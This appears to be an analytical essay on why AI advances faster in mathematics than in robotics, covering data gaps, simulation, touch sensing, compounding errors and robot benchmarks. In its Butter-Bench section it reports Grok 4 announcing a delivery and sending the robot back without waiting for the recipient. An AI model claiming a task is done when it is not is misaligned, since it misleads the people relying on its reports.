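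He also thought that robots badly needed more computing power. He estimated that the ordinary computers of 1991 were a million times better than people at arithmetic, roughly equal to them at chess and proving theorems, and a million times worse at perception and movement. That shortage of computing power has largely disappeared. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) estimates that the brain performs between 10^14 and 10^16 operations per second, 10 to 1,000 times Moravec's figure but still about what a single NVIDIA H100 can do.

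Erdil therefore looks for the brain's advantage in how it learns. The human genome holds about 400 megabytes of information by his count, and the connections in a brain hold roughly 100 terabytes, or 250,000 times as much. So genes can contain only some instincts and the plan for a brain that quickly learns skills such as tying a shoelace. Natural selection has had the most opportunity to improve this plan for abilities that are both very old and very useful for survival, such as seeing and handling things.

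On this basis, Erdil predicted in December 2024 that AI would automate programming and the abstract parts of mathematics and science before the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. His prediction about mathematics has held up very well. Besides evolution, he considered training data, and expected AI to do better where it could train on far more data than a person sees in a lifetime. That advantage in data could explain much of the same pattern without evolution.

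### What a machine can practise

Arvind Narayanan doubts there is any paradox to explain. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he points out that nobody has taken a fair sample of tasks and compared how hard they are for people and for AI. Researchers have little interest in tasks that are easy for both, such as noughts and crosses, or hopeless for both, such as predicting share prices. If they ignore those, the remaining tasks are those on which people and machines differ, and the paradox appears to be true.

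This is a good reason not to treat the paradox as a law. The difference between a proof and a granola bar remains, though, and Narayanan himself suggests a cause for such differences. AI became very good at chess because it could play millions of games and find out immediately who had won, but it can't get quick, accurate feedback on millions of legal arguments.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easy the results are to verify. Training is easier when everyone agrees on what a good result is, when a check takes seconds and tracks quality closely, and when computers can run many checks at once and rank one attempt above another.

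The Riemann proof meets most of these conditions. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. According to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, two independent groups declared "full confidence" in it the next day. Failed attempts at mathematics also use little more than computing time, and some are useful. Anthropic describes an earlier attempt in which Claude did not settle the hypothesis but found a different new result, which it then helped put into Lean.

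A folded towel is also easy to check at a glance, but somebody has to fold it first. If each attempt takes two minutes and crumpling the towel again takes another minute, a robot working day and night would make 480 attempts a day. Doubling that would require a second robot. Wei says this kind of delay is why progress has been so much faster in the digital world than in the physical one.

Wei's evidence has a weakness like the one Narayanan found in Moravec's. Wei observes that AI has solved most of the benchmarks proposed for it, and that nearly all of these were easy to verify. But benchmarks that are hard to verify rarely become popular, so there are few failures to compare with the successes.

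Walking is a better test because the explanations based on evolution and practice lead to different predictions about it. Animals walked for hundreds of millions of years before humans used screwdrivers. If older skills were always harder for robots, robots should have learned to use tools before they learned to walk. Instead, they can run a half-marathon but still struggle to connect a cable. Computer vision also counts against a purely evolutionary account. Sight is ancient, and people used to cite it as a standard example of the paradox, but Narayanan notes that they stopped after deep learning made object recognition much better in about 2012.

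How easily a machine can practise a task therefore seems to be a better guide than evolution to what machines will learn next. Evolution still helps to explain why people do physical tasks so well with so little practice, and why they expect a machine that can prove theorems to be able to put the shopping away. Some mental tasks may also be hard for machines. Williams considers it possible that AI could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding, which needs no dexterity but is very hard to practise a million times.

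### A hundred thousand years of data

Language models began with an enormous amount of text that people had already written for other reasons, but nothing similar exists for robots. *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025), an editorial by Ken Goldberg in *Science Robotics*, estimates the size of this gap. Goldberg is a roboticist at Berkeley and a co-founder of Ambi Robotics, which makes parcel-sorting machines.

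Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or look at all the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. A robot needs video matched with the commands that moved each of its motors. The largest such dataset yet reported held about one year of this data, which many people had collected in less than a year by steering robots through the same tasks again and again. At that rate, he writes, a robot with as much data as ChatGPT would be ready in 100,000 years.

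The sum depends on several assumptions:

- An hour of reading is worth about as much to a language model as an hour of recorded movement is to a robot.
- Robots need as much data as language models do.
- Only recordings that include motor commands count.
- People will go on collecting data at the same rate.

The last assumption is the least realistic, and Goldberg does not believe it himself. If 10,000 robots each recorded 12 hours a day, they would produce 5,000 years of data every year and reach his total of 100,000 years in 20 years. With 100,000 robots, it would take two. The assumption about how much data robots need is also doubtful. A six-year-old who can dress herself and pour a drink has been awake for only about three years. The 100,000-year figure is therefore a rough measure of how much data today's methods might need, not a minimum for every possible learner.

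Varied data is harder to obtain than many hours of data. Thousands of industrial robots already work around the clock, but their owners save little of the data, and a robot would learn very little about kitchens from a million recordings of the same weld. Goldberg's solution is to begin with jobs in which only the objects vary. Over four years, Ambi's machines sorted more than 100 million parcels and recorded about 200,000 hours of data, or nearly 23 years' worth, by Goldberg's account. They used conventional engineering for whatever the AI could not yet do reliably. The company then used the data to teach them the related skill of stacking parcels. Goldberg has a commercial interest in this approach, but he accepts that AI trained purely on data will eventually overtake the conventional methods.

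Other companies pay directly for varied data. The Hindustan Times describes Asimov, a San Francisco start-up that pays people to wear sensors while they work and also runs a cleaning business. The first three-hour cleaning visit is free, and later ones start at $10 an hour because a home Asimov has already recorded is worth less as data. In Shanghai, AgiBot has a 3,000-square-metre "data factory" that includes a mock convenience store, where people steer robots through the day's tasks.

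### Why dancing is easier than packing

Simulation would solve the data problem if it were accurate enough. A computer can simulate a movement thousands of times in seconds without a real robot falling over. Robots learned to walk, dance and do backflips largely this way. These movements are easier to simulate accurately because the manufacturer knows the weight of every limb and the strength of every motor, and the floor doesn't move.

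Packing a suitcase involves many physical details that nobody has measured. Goldberg lists changing contacts between edges and surfaces, tiny deformations of the material, and friction that depends on microscopic roughness. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. A robot may therefore learn to handle objects very well in simulation but fail with real ones.

The simplest possible grip already shows the problem. Two fingers squeeze a glass of weight W from opposite sides, each with force N. Friction holds the glass up as long as

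2 × μ × N ≥ W

where μ measures how well the fingers grip the surface. Suppose the glass weighs 4 newtons, or about 400 grams. If μ is 0.5, each finger has to press with at least 4 newtons. If the glass is wet and μ falls to 0.2, each must press with 10. A robot that has only practised on dry glasses will drop this one, and if it always squeezes hard to be safe, it will crush a paper cup. A bag of crisps is much worse than either because its shape changes as the fingers close.

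Programmers can vary the friction in a simulation, just as they can scatter obstacles around a simulated floor to teach a robot not to trip. But they have to know what to vary, and for soft objects the list is very long. Jim Fan, who directs robotics research at NVIDIA, describes a robot trained this way as a "blind gymnast", according to the Hindustan Times. It performs a practised routine very well, but not when it meets something that was not in the simulation, such as a kerb or a small child.

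Many of the robots on sale are nevertheless meant for performing. Counterpoint, a research firm that the newspaper cites, estimates that more than 60 per cent of robot shipments in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, research or collecting data.

### Hands without touch

Rodney Brooks thinks most companies are collecting the wrong data. In his September 2025 essay on dexterity, he calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to match people at manual work within decades. Figure and Tesla were planning to train their robots mainly on video of people using their hands, but video doesn't record what the hands feel.

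Speech recognition, image labelling and language models are great successes of machine learning. Brooks points out that engineers first prepared the data in ways that suited the task, although the systems seem to have learned everything from raw data. Telephone companies had already worked out which parts of a sound people need to understand speech. Cameras preserve the arrangement of a scene, and writing divides language into units. Each system relied on an existing technology for recording something so that a person elsewhere could make sense of it. Nobody has ever had a reason to record touch and play it back to someone else, so engineers do not know which parts of it matter.

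A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, with around 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some respond to gentle pressure, others to the faint vibration of an object starting to slip. Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She fumbles in the box, fails to pick up a match from the table, and needs about four times as long.

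But she does light the match, and Brooks's critics could reasonably emphasise that. One of his readers mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from other people's and would not be enough for factory work or nursing. He said nobody could find the right object in the inside pocket of a bag without seeing or feeling it. He is probably right about the pocket, but these cases suggest that sight can replace touch in quite a lot of household work, though more slowly.

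Tests on robots suggest the same. People steering the arms in the RoboDojo test succeeded every time, although operators of such systems usually feel very little of what the robot touches. Those tasks therefore did not strictly require a better sense of touch, though it might have made them easier to learn.

Another reader pointed out that language models mastered language without experience of the things that words refer to, which experts had long believed impossible. This is the most awkward precedent for Brooks, and he counts it among the results that astonished him. On robots, he replies that the existing approaches will not be able to learn the tasks at all, even slowly. He does give some credit to academic work on touch, such as that of Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT. The group has attached a robot hand to a glove, about 10 centimetres from the wearer's own hand. The robot hand copies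 the wearer's finger movements and records touch data from its sensors as it handles objects.

Brooks's argument about durability is easier to defend. The standard robot hand is still a pair of parallel jaws, a design from the mid-1960s, and one German manufacturer sells more than 1,000 varieties of it. Many laboratories have built hands with jointed fingers, but Brooks wrote that, as of 2025, none was strong and durable enough for real industrial use.

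A year later, people disagreed about how far this was still true. The Hindustan Times reported that the best robot hands now match or surpass the dexterity of a human hand, while *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026) called current robot hands "a pale imitation". These judgements conflict less than they seem to because they are based on different criteria. A human hand can bend in roughly two dozen independent ways, and Newman agrees that some robot hands can bend in 27. But he objects that no robot hand combines flexibility with human sensitivity, strength and reliability. He links to a more favourable assessment, which rates some new hands as roughly equal to human ones in dexterity and sensing, but not in strength, robustness or ease of manufacture.

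Robot hands differ from human hands mainly in sensing. Ludovic Righetti, who runs a robotics laboratory at New York University, told the Hindustan Times that robot hands are less sensitive than human ones. People can easily find a single grain of sand by touch. Newman reports that some companies have fitted thousands of sensors into one fingertip, so the number of sensors is no longer the main obstacle, but none of these fingertips can withstand heavy use.

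A robot's wiring also has to withstand repeated bending. The robot maker Reflex wants its wires to survive at least 20 million bends. A robot that bent them once every two seconds without a break would reach that number in about 15 months.

### Heat, batteries and falls

Legs add problems that better AI may do little to solve. A standing humanoid's motors have to work just to keep it upright, which makes them hot. In 2025, researchers at Stanford and Simon Fraser University built a system for steering a humanoid's whole body, and Understanding AI reports that the motors tended to overheat after five to ten minutes, especially when the robot crouched. If the researchers kept going, the robot shut down and collapsed. Unitree's G1 used to need half an hour or more of rest after carrying a light box for five minutes. The present version can work for 5 to 15 minutes for every 10 minutes of rest,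 or between a third and three-fifths of the time.

A larger battery keeps a robot going longer but makes it heavier, so its motors use more power and produce more heat. People save energy by storing some of it in their tendons at each step and reusing it in the next. According to Brooks, most current humanoids instead have stiff legs and powerful motors that pump in energy whenever the robot loses its balance. If the robot falls anyway, that energy goes into its swinging metal legs.

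Walking robots become much more dangerous as they get bigger. A robot twice as tall, with the same proportions, has eight times the mass, and Brooks calculates that it needs at least eight times the energy to make the same movements. If it falls, it releases about 16 times as much energy, because it is eight times as heavy and falls from twice the height. People who have stood safely beside a small humanoid may therefore underestimate the danger of a full-sized one. Brooks advises staying three metres away from full-sized humanoids when they are walking.

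Some faults appear only after long use. A few of Agility Robotics' humanoids began to fall over whenever they crouched, and worked perfectly once they stood up again. A circuit board in the leg had flexed slightly with every step until, after thousands of steps, crouching disconnected a cable.

Wheeled robots avoid most of these problems, but they cannot use stairs. Arms bolted to tables have no trouble with balance or batteries, yet they also failed most of the tasks in RoboDojo. Heat and falls can therefore explain why humanoids are slow to leave their enclosures, but not why robots are clumsy.

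### A hundred steps in a row

A robot that can do every part of a job may still hardly ever finish it. If a job has n steps, and the robot has the same independent chance p of succeeding at each, then

chance of finishing the job = p^n

A robot that succeeds at each step 99 per cent of the time will complete a 100-step task only 37 per cent of the time. Raising its success rate per step to 99.9 per cent raises that figure to 90 per cent. Even emptying a dishwasher that holds 50 things takes 100 steps, because the robot has to pick up each one and put it somewhere.

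| Success at each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | practically never |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A robot can still finish a job after a failure, however, if it notices the failure and corrects it. If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time and the robot recovers from two-thirds of its failures, only one step in 300 ruins the job, and the chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37 to 72 per cent. If it recovers from nine failures in ten, the chance is 90 per cent, the same as if it failed a tenth as often. Teaching a robot to pick up a dropped sock may be much easier than teaching it never to drop one, but some failures, such as dropping an egg, cannot be corrected.

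The assumption that steps are independent is also too simple, because robots tend to fail repeatedly at the same things. A robot might do every step of a 100-step job correctly in 99 homes and none in the hundredth, where the cupboards have unusual handles. Its average would be 99 per cent per step, but it would finish the job in 99 homes out of 100, instead of the 37 expected if steps were independent. But one mistake can also cause the next, as when a badly placed plate makes the whole stack unstable.

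The Riemann proof could run to 17 million lines because Lean rejects any faulty line, and rewriting that line does not damage the others. Without this check, by the same arithmetic, even a one-in-a-million chance of error in each line would leave only about a one-in-24-million chance of getting them all right. AI can therefore recover easily from nearly every mistake in mathematics. A robot doing physical work can recover this easily only some of the time, and it has to notice the mistake itself.

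Parcel sorting is profitable partly because it avoids long chains of steps. Based on Ambi's totals, each machine sorts about 500 parcels an hour, and Goldberg says a machine drops one a few times an hour. Three drops an hour would mean a success rate of about 99.4 per cent. At that rate, a robot would finish a 100-step job only about 55 per cent of the time, but each parcel is a separate job, and a person can pick up the ones that fall.

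Longer jobs also require the robot to remember what it has already done. Its sensors can produce a terabyte of data a day, far too much for a model to hold in its context. Understanding AI reports that Physical Intelligence's latest model compresses its observations into text and can remember up to 15 minutes. That would be enough for the dishwasher but not for painting a room.

### How the optimists hope to catch up

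People who expect faster progress mostly accept that data are scarce, but think they have found ways to get more or need less. The cheapest source is video of people. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, a third of his total, but says that computers cannot yet recover precise three-dimensional movements of fingers and objects from flat video. Companies can partly solve this problem by making their own recordings. Tesla's workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they fold T-shirts and pick things up.

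Figure has the best result for this approach so far. Broad training on human behaviour raised its robots' success rate at three chores in unfamiliar homes from 8 to 56 per cent. This is strong evidence against the claim that watching people teaches robots nothing, but weaker evidence against Brooks's argument about touch. Folding towels and T-shirts is much less demanding than lighting a match. In a passage that Brooks quotes, Holson explains that folding them needs little force, no feeling in the fingers, and a precision of only one to three centimetres.

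Researchers also hope to replace hand-written simulations with learned ones, called world models. A world model learns from recordings how a scene changes, then predicts what would happen if the robot acted differently, so the robot can practise in simulation. Moravec described a similar idea in 1991, with a robot that rehearses cooking beef Stroganoff in a simulated kitchen until it stops hitting its elbow on the cabinet. If a model could learn how a bag of crisps behaves from enough examples, nobody would have to write down the physics. The Hindustan Times reports that Waymo and Wayve already train self-driving cars this way, but that world models struggle with situations outside their training data. Driving is also a fairly easy test, because a good driver avoids touching anything with the car.

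The most ambitious hope is that robots will follow a scaling law, as language models did. Under such a law, each doubling of the data reduces a model's errors by about the same fraction, so a company can predict from small experiments what a larger one will achieve. Figure found such a pattern in its models' predictions of movement, but has not published the same comparison for finished chores. How much a scaling law helps depends on the size of the fraction. If every doubling of the data cut a robot's failures by 30 per cent, going from 99 to 99.9 per cent reliability would take between six and seven doublings, or about 90 times as much data, which a rich company could probably collect. If every doubling cut failures by only 10 per cent, it would take about 22 doublings, or about four million times as much data.

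Progress in robotics could also speed up suddenly. Narayanan, who is no enthusiast for fast timelines, warns against taking comfort from its slow pace so far. The main scientific ideas behind deep learning existed before Moravec published his book, but computer vision improved little for decades until researchers began to use graphics chips.

Generalist and Skild AI say their latest models can learn from a single demonstration, which would be another way around the data shortage. Physical Intelligence's robot had needed 176 examples to learn to turn a sock inside out. One example is enough only if the model has already done most of the learning, so broad data would still be necessary. But a company would no longer have to collect new data for every task, which has been one of the largest costs of putting a robot to work.

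Understanding AI gives no success rate for either model. That matters a great deal for Skild's ten-minute tasks, which can contain dozens of steps. Even if a robot learned a job from one video and then did each step correctly 99 per cent of the time, it would still need a good way to recover from mistakes before it could work unsupervised.

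## Will better general AI make robots competent?

Robotics companies are trying to make specialised robot models more general. Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, expects the breakthrough to come from general AI instead. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because people have long done skilled work through remote-controlled machines.

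### The argument from remote work

The argument has three premises:

1. Remote work includes jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation. An AI that can do all of it must be good at real-time control, spatial reasoning, predicting how objects behave, and learning as it goes.
2. A machine under competent control can do skilled physical work. People have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have also built underwater structures and performed surgery by remote control.
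3. Operating a robot requires no important skill beyond those in the first premise.

Binder adds that the hardware doesn't have to be very good. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch. Robots may not even need to hold tools, since a factory could bolt the tool to the arm.

Operating a machine from a distance is a remote job, so the argument depends on whether Binder's definition of "every" remote job includes it. If it does, the conclusion is true by definition but doesn't show when robots will become competent, because an AI could do 95 per cent of remote jobs and still be hopeless with a gripper. If it doesn't, the argument rests on the first and third premises, and tests of current AI can help show whether they are true. Binder doesn't think current AI is close to doing every remote job, and he has tried and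 failed to automate his own.

### The same arm with a person in control

PhAIL, short for Physical AI Leaderboard, is a good test of the second premise because people and AI models control the same robot arm. According to Robotics and Automation News (2026), the company Positronic Robotics introduced it to measure robots as a warehouse would, for example by units per hour. The results in November 2026 were:

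| Who or what controlled the arm | Success rate | Tasks per minute | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person, by teleoperation | 94.7% | 1.83 | 33 seconds |
| The most reliable dedicated robot model | 71.2% | 3.08 | 19 seconds |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model | 64.1% | 0.45 | 133 seconds |

In May, the benchmark in *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) used a single arm with a two-fingered gripper to move wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. Four dedicated models had each trained on the same 449 demonstrations, about 13 hours' worth. The analysis covered 995 runs. People controlled the arm in 396 of them, and each model controlled it in 118 to 165. A scheduler chose the models at random, and the staff member watching the arm did not know which one was running.

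In May the best models took about seven times as long per item as a person, whereas in November the most reliable model was faster than a person. Some of that difference may not be progress, because the tasks had probably changed. People needed 10.5 seconds for each item in May and 33 seconds for each task in November.

The human result is strong evidence that the arm, gripper and cameras were good enough for these tasks. With the same equipment, the dedicated model failed more than five times as often as people did, and Astra nearly seven times as often. Better control could therefore prevent most of the models' failures without changing the hardware. The human operators' 5.3 per cent failure rate could be due to their own mistakes or to the equipment.

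This supports Binder's second premise for picking things up, but much less for plumbing or nursing. Engineers built the machines in Binder's historical examples for particular kinds of work, and Binder notes that remote control was worthwhile only where a person couldn't be present. The examples also provide little evidence about whether a robot would survive years of use, the subject of Brooks's more defensible objection to robot hands.

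### What general models can do with a robot

In July 2026, general models were still very bad at controlling robots directly. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) connected several of them to a simulated arm and gave them kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. The models chose each gripper movement themselves, and the simulation paused while they did so. The best, Claude Mythos Preview, completed 5.5 per cent of the tasks. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* gives 86 per cent for MolmoAct, a dedicated robot model.

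OpenAI released Astra in September. Robocurve, an independent evaluator, found that Astra could put a block into a bowl 95 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. OpenAI had already shown Astra making 3D models of a house, a circuit board and a car transmission, which led people to wonder whether it would also be good with robots. The spatial skill useful for design work on a computer seems to have carried over to a robot arm, which fits Binder's first premise well.

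In their tests, Berman and colleagues found that giving models more time to think made little difference in most cases and sometimes made the models worse. They attribute the gains between generations to other things, such as better vision and a better understanding of three-dimensional space. An AI can therefore become much better at mathematics while improving little at using a robot's gripper.

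Astra has also beaten dedicated models in simulation. unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026) reports that in an Nvidia test, Astra succeeded 74.8 per cent of the time without any extra training on robot data, while the best dedicated model on the test's leaderboard had reached 51.0 per cent. But each success cost about $36 in computing. A simpler set-up cut the cost to about $2 and the success rate to 66.3 per cent, and Astra still took nearly 19 seconds on average to decide what to do next. The dedicated models that Nvidia ran itself needed only milliseconds, though they succeeded much less often.

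Astra won in Nvidia's simulation but lost on PhAIL's real arm, and the choice of tasks may explain part of the difference. Astra also briefly led the simulated part of RoboDojo, and Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* looked at where its points came from. Astra did extremely well on tasks that needed knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but struggled with precise movements. The strongest dedicated models showed the opposite pattern, so a few more tasks like inserting tubes into a rack could have put one of them first.

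Humanoids are harder to control than tabletop robot arms. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong describes a test that the research firm Artificial Analysis released on 25 November. Nine general AI models wrote code to direct a simulated Unitree G1, while a separate program kept it balanced. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71 points out of 100, compared with 46 for the original GPT-6 Astra. All nine models got full marks for steering through a warehouse without moving any packages, but none put any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they racked only five dishes in total. The main problem was grasping. Every time a robot moved a box onto a shelf, it squeezed the box between its palms without closing its fingers.

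Speed may be easier to improve than grasping. Robocurve had the AI model Astra stand up three bottles with real robot arms, first using the original control software and then a version that let it change the speed of movements and send several commands at once. The median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, and successes rose from five out of ten to ten out of ten. Because the model was the same, some of what looks like a lack of ability in the AI is a limitation of the software connecting it to the arms.

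But a standing robot can't go even a few seconds between decisions. Berman and colleagues estimate that balancing a legged robot in real time requires about 83 decisions a second, while general models made one every 2.5 to 5 seconds without extended reasoning. The models would have to become at least 200 times faster. A smaller program will probably handle balance for some time, much as reflexes do in people.

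### Seeing what is in front of the robot

A general model also has to see properly, and its vision is less reliable than its reasoning. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. One question was how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 per cent when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped much less with visual questions than with questions about text and symbols.

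The consistent score is more relevant to a robot, which has to look again after almost every movement. If it read each scene correctly 97 per cent of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would get through 20 looks without an error only 54 per cent of the time. The real figure could be better or worse, because Kelly and colleagues' exam isn't a fair sample of what a robot sees (they chose questions on which a failure would be surprising), and because a robot can often correct a mistake by looking again. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate test with 2,876 visual tasks, also found consistent weaknesses on things that people see easily.

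Berman and colleagues' results suggest a more specific problem. The models they tested seem to recognise most objects but have trouble working out where the objects are in relation to the robot. Newer Claude models did slightly worse when a written description replaced the camera image, so they were getting useful information from the picture. Adding a map of distances made little difference, but the models did much better with a cursor they could place on an object to learn what it was and how far away. With the cursor, Mythos Preview's success rate on ten tasks rose from 6 to 32 per cent. A compass was similarly useful for walking robots.

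In one real-world trial, Claude Opus 4.6 was steering a robot dog down a corridor with a crosshair drawn on its camera view. It recognised a small rubbish bin, reasoned that the bin was left of the crosshair and so out of the way, and walked the dog into it. The dog got a leg caught and dragged the bin for a couple of metres.

### Running an errand without hands

Some tests remove the need for dexterity to measure planning separately. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), from the company Andon Labs, put language models in charge of a small wheeled robot with a camera and no arms. The robot's task was to help deliver butter in a home or office. It had to find the packages by the door, work out which one contained butter, notice if the recipient had moved, and wait for them to take the butter. The models gave simple commands such as "drive" and "take a photo", so they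 did not need to control any joints.

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40 per cent of the tasks. Three people with the same controls, and no prior knowledge of the building or the tasks, averaged 95 per cent. No model detected that the recipient was missing and requested their new location. Grok 4 announced a delivery and sent the robot back to its charger six seconds later, without waiting for anyone to pick up the butter. Google's version of Gemini for robots completed 27 per cent of the tasks, fewer than the general version.

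Each model had only five attempts at each task, and the models are all now more than a year old. The closest follow-up is the set of navigation tests in *Claude plays robotics*, where Mythos Preview scored 54 out of 100 on eleven tasks, including finding the way through a maze and returning home from memory. In a less formal trial, no model could guide a real robot dog once around the office corridors using vision alone. Some failed to detect that they had passed a turning. Route planning therefore remains a weakness when it depends on remembering where the robot has been.

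General models are much better at writing the software that connects a robot to a computer. In Anthropic's original Project Fetch, in August 2025, two teams of employees with no robotics expertise tried to make a robot dog retrieve a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated most of the exercise with Claude Opus 4.7 working almost alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop, approved commands and told Claude when to move on.

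On the four tasks both teams had completed, the team without Claude had taken 361 minutes and the team with Claude had taken 181. Opus 4.7 took under ten minutes and wrote about a tenth as much code as the team with Claude. Less than a year earlier, Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the job alone because it got stuck connecting to the robot.

Opus 4.7 still couldn't fetch the ball. It moved the robot dog behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the starting point, but with too little control to bring it back. People steering the robot by hand had managed to fetch the ball after practice, by watching where it went and adjusting the next nudge. A researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that fetched the ball, so the robot was capable of the task.

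### Can one model plan while another moves?

Many robotics companies use a language model to decide what to do and a smaller model to turn each instruction into movements. Google's SayCan system divided the work in a similar way in 2022. Its language model could work out that cleaning up a spill meant first finding a rag, but it could not move the arm to pick one up.

Theophile Gervet, president of the robotics start-up Genesis AI, wants to keep this division. He told Understanding AI that companies like his should build skills that take five to ten minutes to carry out and that he expects general AI companies to solve long-range planning. Alex Gajewski, a co-founder of the robotics laboratory Pantograph, goes further, arguing in the Hindustan Times that once robots can reliably perform a series of dexterous acts, the intelligence to chain them into complex tasks will already exist. The results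 of Butter-Bench and the office corridor tests make this doubtful for the models tested, though planning may well improve before dexterity does.

Understanding AI objects that planning and movement may not separate cleanly, because people often change their plan after learning something from a small step. Suppose a robot is taking apart a cupboard and a screw turns without coming out. A person would feel this at once and stop turning. If the movement model sends the planner only a failure signal, the planner may repeat the step.

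Berman and colleagues tested such a partnership by letting general models supervise MolmoAct. The supervisor could accept, change or replace each movement that MolmoAct proposed. On familiar tasks, every supervised system did worse than MolmoAct alone. Mythos Preview did worse than some older Claude models because it overruled good suggestions too often. But on three new tasks that MolmoAct could never complete alone, Mythos Preview succeeded a significant part of the time. Supervision therefore helped only in the new situations, and the models were not very good at distinguishing these from familiar ones.

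There is still a strong practical case for using two models. The largest robot models in wide use have about 15 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Astra is thought to have trillions and is far too big to run on a robot. A robot controlled from a distant data centre would also depend on its network connection. Understanding Robots notes that even a half-second delay could cause a serious accident, and that Sunday Robotics moved its software onto the robot because home Wi-Fi had become less reliable than the model.

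OpenAI has closed its robotics team and moved the researchers into its main research group, because it found that models such as Astra could control robots directly. According to unwire.hk, Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, takes this to mean that OpenAI no longer sees robotics as a special problem, but he still thinks robots will need small onboard models. The decision is only weak evidence about the technology, since OpenAI was also under pressure to cut costs. OpenAI says it is still developing its own humanoid, which Sam Altman hopes to show in 2027.

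Meanwhile, dedicated models are acquiring some of the common sense that was supposed to come from the planner. When Generalist's latest model had to put a block into a bowl covered with paper, it removed the paper without being told to. Claude Opus 5 could also do this by controlling a robot directly, but took seven minutes instead of seven seconds.

A general AI company also can't yet simply buy short skills. In October 2026 Generalist and Physical Intelligence opened waiting lists for customers who want to use their models over the internet. Physical Intelligence has customers upload their own data and adapt the model to their task, and it asks on its form how many hours of teleoperation they have recorded. A planner can't use a skill that nobody has yet taught the robot, so better planning alone does little about the shortage of robot data.

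The division will probably work best for errands whose steps hardly affect one another, such as putting away the shopping, and much less well for repairs, where each step reveals what the next one should be.

### Would faster research mean faster testing?

General AI could also help indirectly, by doing robotics research. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) let coding agents run experiments on up to eight real two-armed robots. People first helped the agents build a way to reset each task and check the result automatically. The agents then read the literature, changed the training code, tried it on the robots and studied the failures, all without further help.

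The agents taught the robots to insert pins into 4-millimetre holes and cut a zip tie, with success rates of up to 99 per cent. These rates overstate how reliable the robots were on a single try, because a robot could retry up to eight times. If the tries were independent, a robot that succeeded in just over 40 per cent of them would reach the same score. Still, noticing a failure and recovering from it is a useful skill.

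All three agents learned to push a T-shaped block into position in simulation, but two failed with the real block, where friction and the robot's behaviour varied between attempts. Using eight robots instead of one only cut the time for this task from about five hours to two, as the robots often stood idle while the agents read logs, wrote code or caught up with one another's results. A faster AI would shorten those pauses, so the work could speed up considerably before the robots became the bottleneck.

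Better statistics can also reduce the number of trials needed. Arkhangelskiy calculates that distinguishing two models whose success rates differ by five percentage points would take 600 to 1,500 paired trials per object if researchers recorded only success or failure. Comparing the full pattern of completion times distinguished two of the three closest pairs of models with 30 trials or fewer per object. AI could design and analyse such tests cheaply, but people would still have to control the conditions. Moving one camera and a bin to the other side of the arm changed one model's completion rate by 22 percentage points.

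Proving that a robot is reliable takes much longer than finding out which of two models is better. To be 95 per cent confident that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a company needs about 3,000 successes in a row. For a ten-minute chore, that is 500 hours, or three weeks for one robot running day and night. AI can't make the chore itself much shorter, but a company can finish the trials in five hours by running 100 robots at the same time, provided that it also varies the homes and objects.

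Testing many robots for a short time doesn't reveal faults caused by wear. In Agility's humanoids, a cable came loose only after the same leg had taken thousands of steps, and a hundred robots taking 100 steps each would not reveal a fault like that. An AI might predict the fault from the design, or suggest a harsher test that brings it on sooner. Otherwise the engineers have to keep one robot walking until something breaks.

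## Does an intelligence explosion need robots?

An intelligence explosion could begin while robots still struggle with tasks such as changing a duvet cover, because AI research happens mostly on computers and people already do the physical work behind it. But clumsy robots may affect how long an explosion lasts and how much of the world it changes.

### What AI research uses

To improve a model, a company needs ideas, code, computing time, chips, electricity and data. Some of these depend on physical work much more than others.

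| What research uses | Physical work behind it |
|---|---|
| Ideas and code | Almost none |
| Computing time | Installing machines and replacing failed parts |
| Chips | Mining, making the equipment, building and running factories |
| Electricity | Building power stations and transmission lines |
| Data from software, such as whether a program runs | None beyond the computing time |
| Data from the physical world | Laboratory work; recording people and robots |

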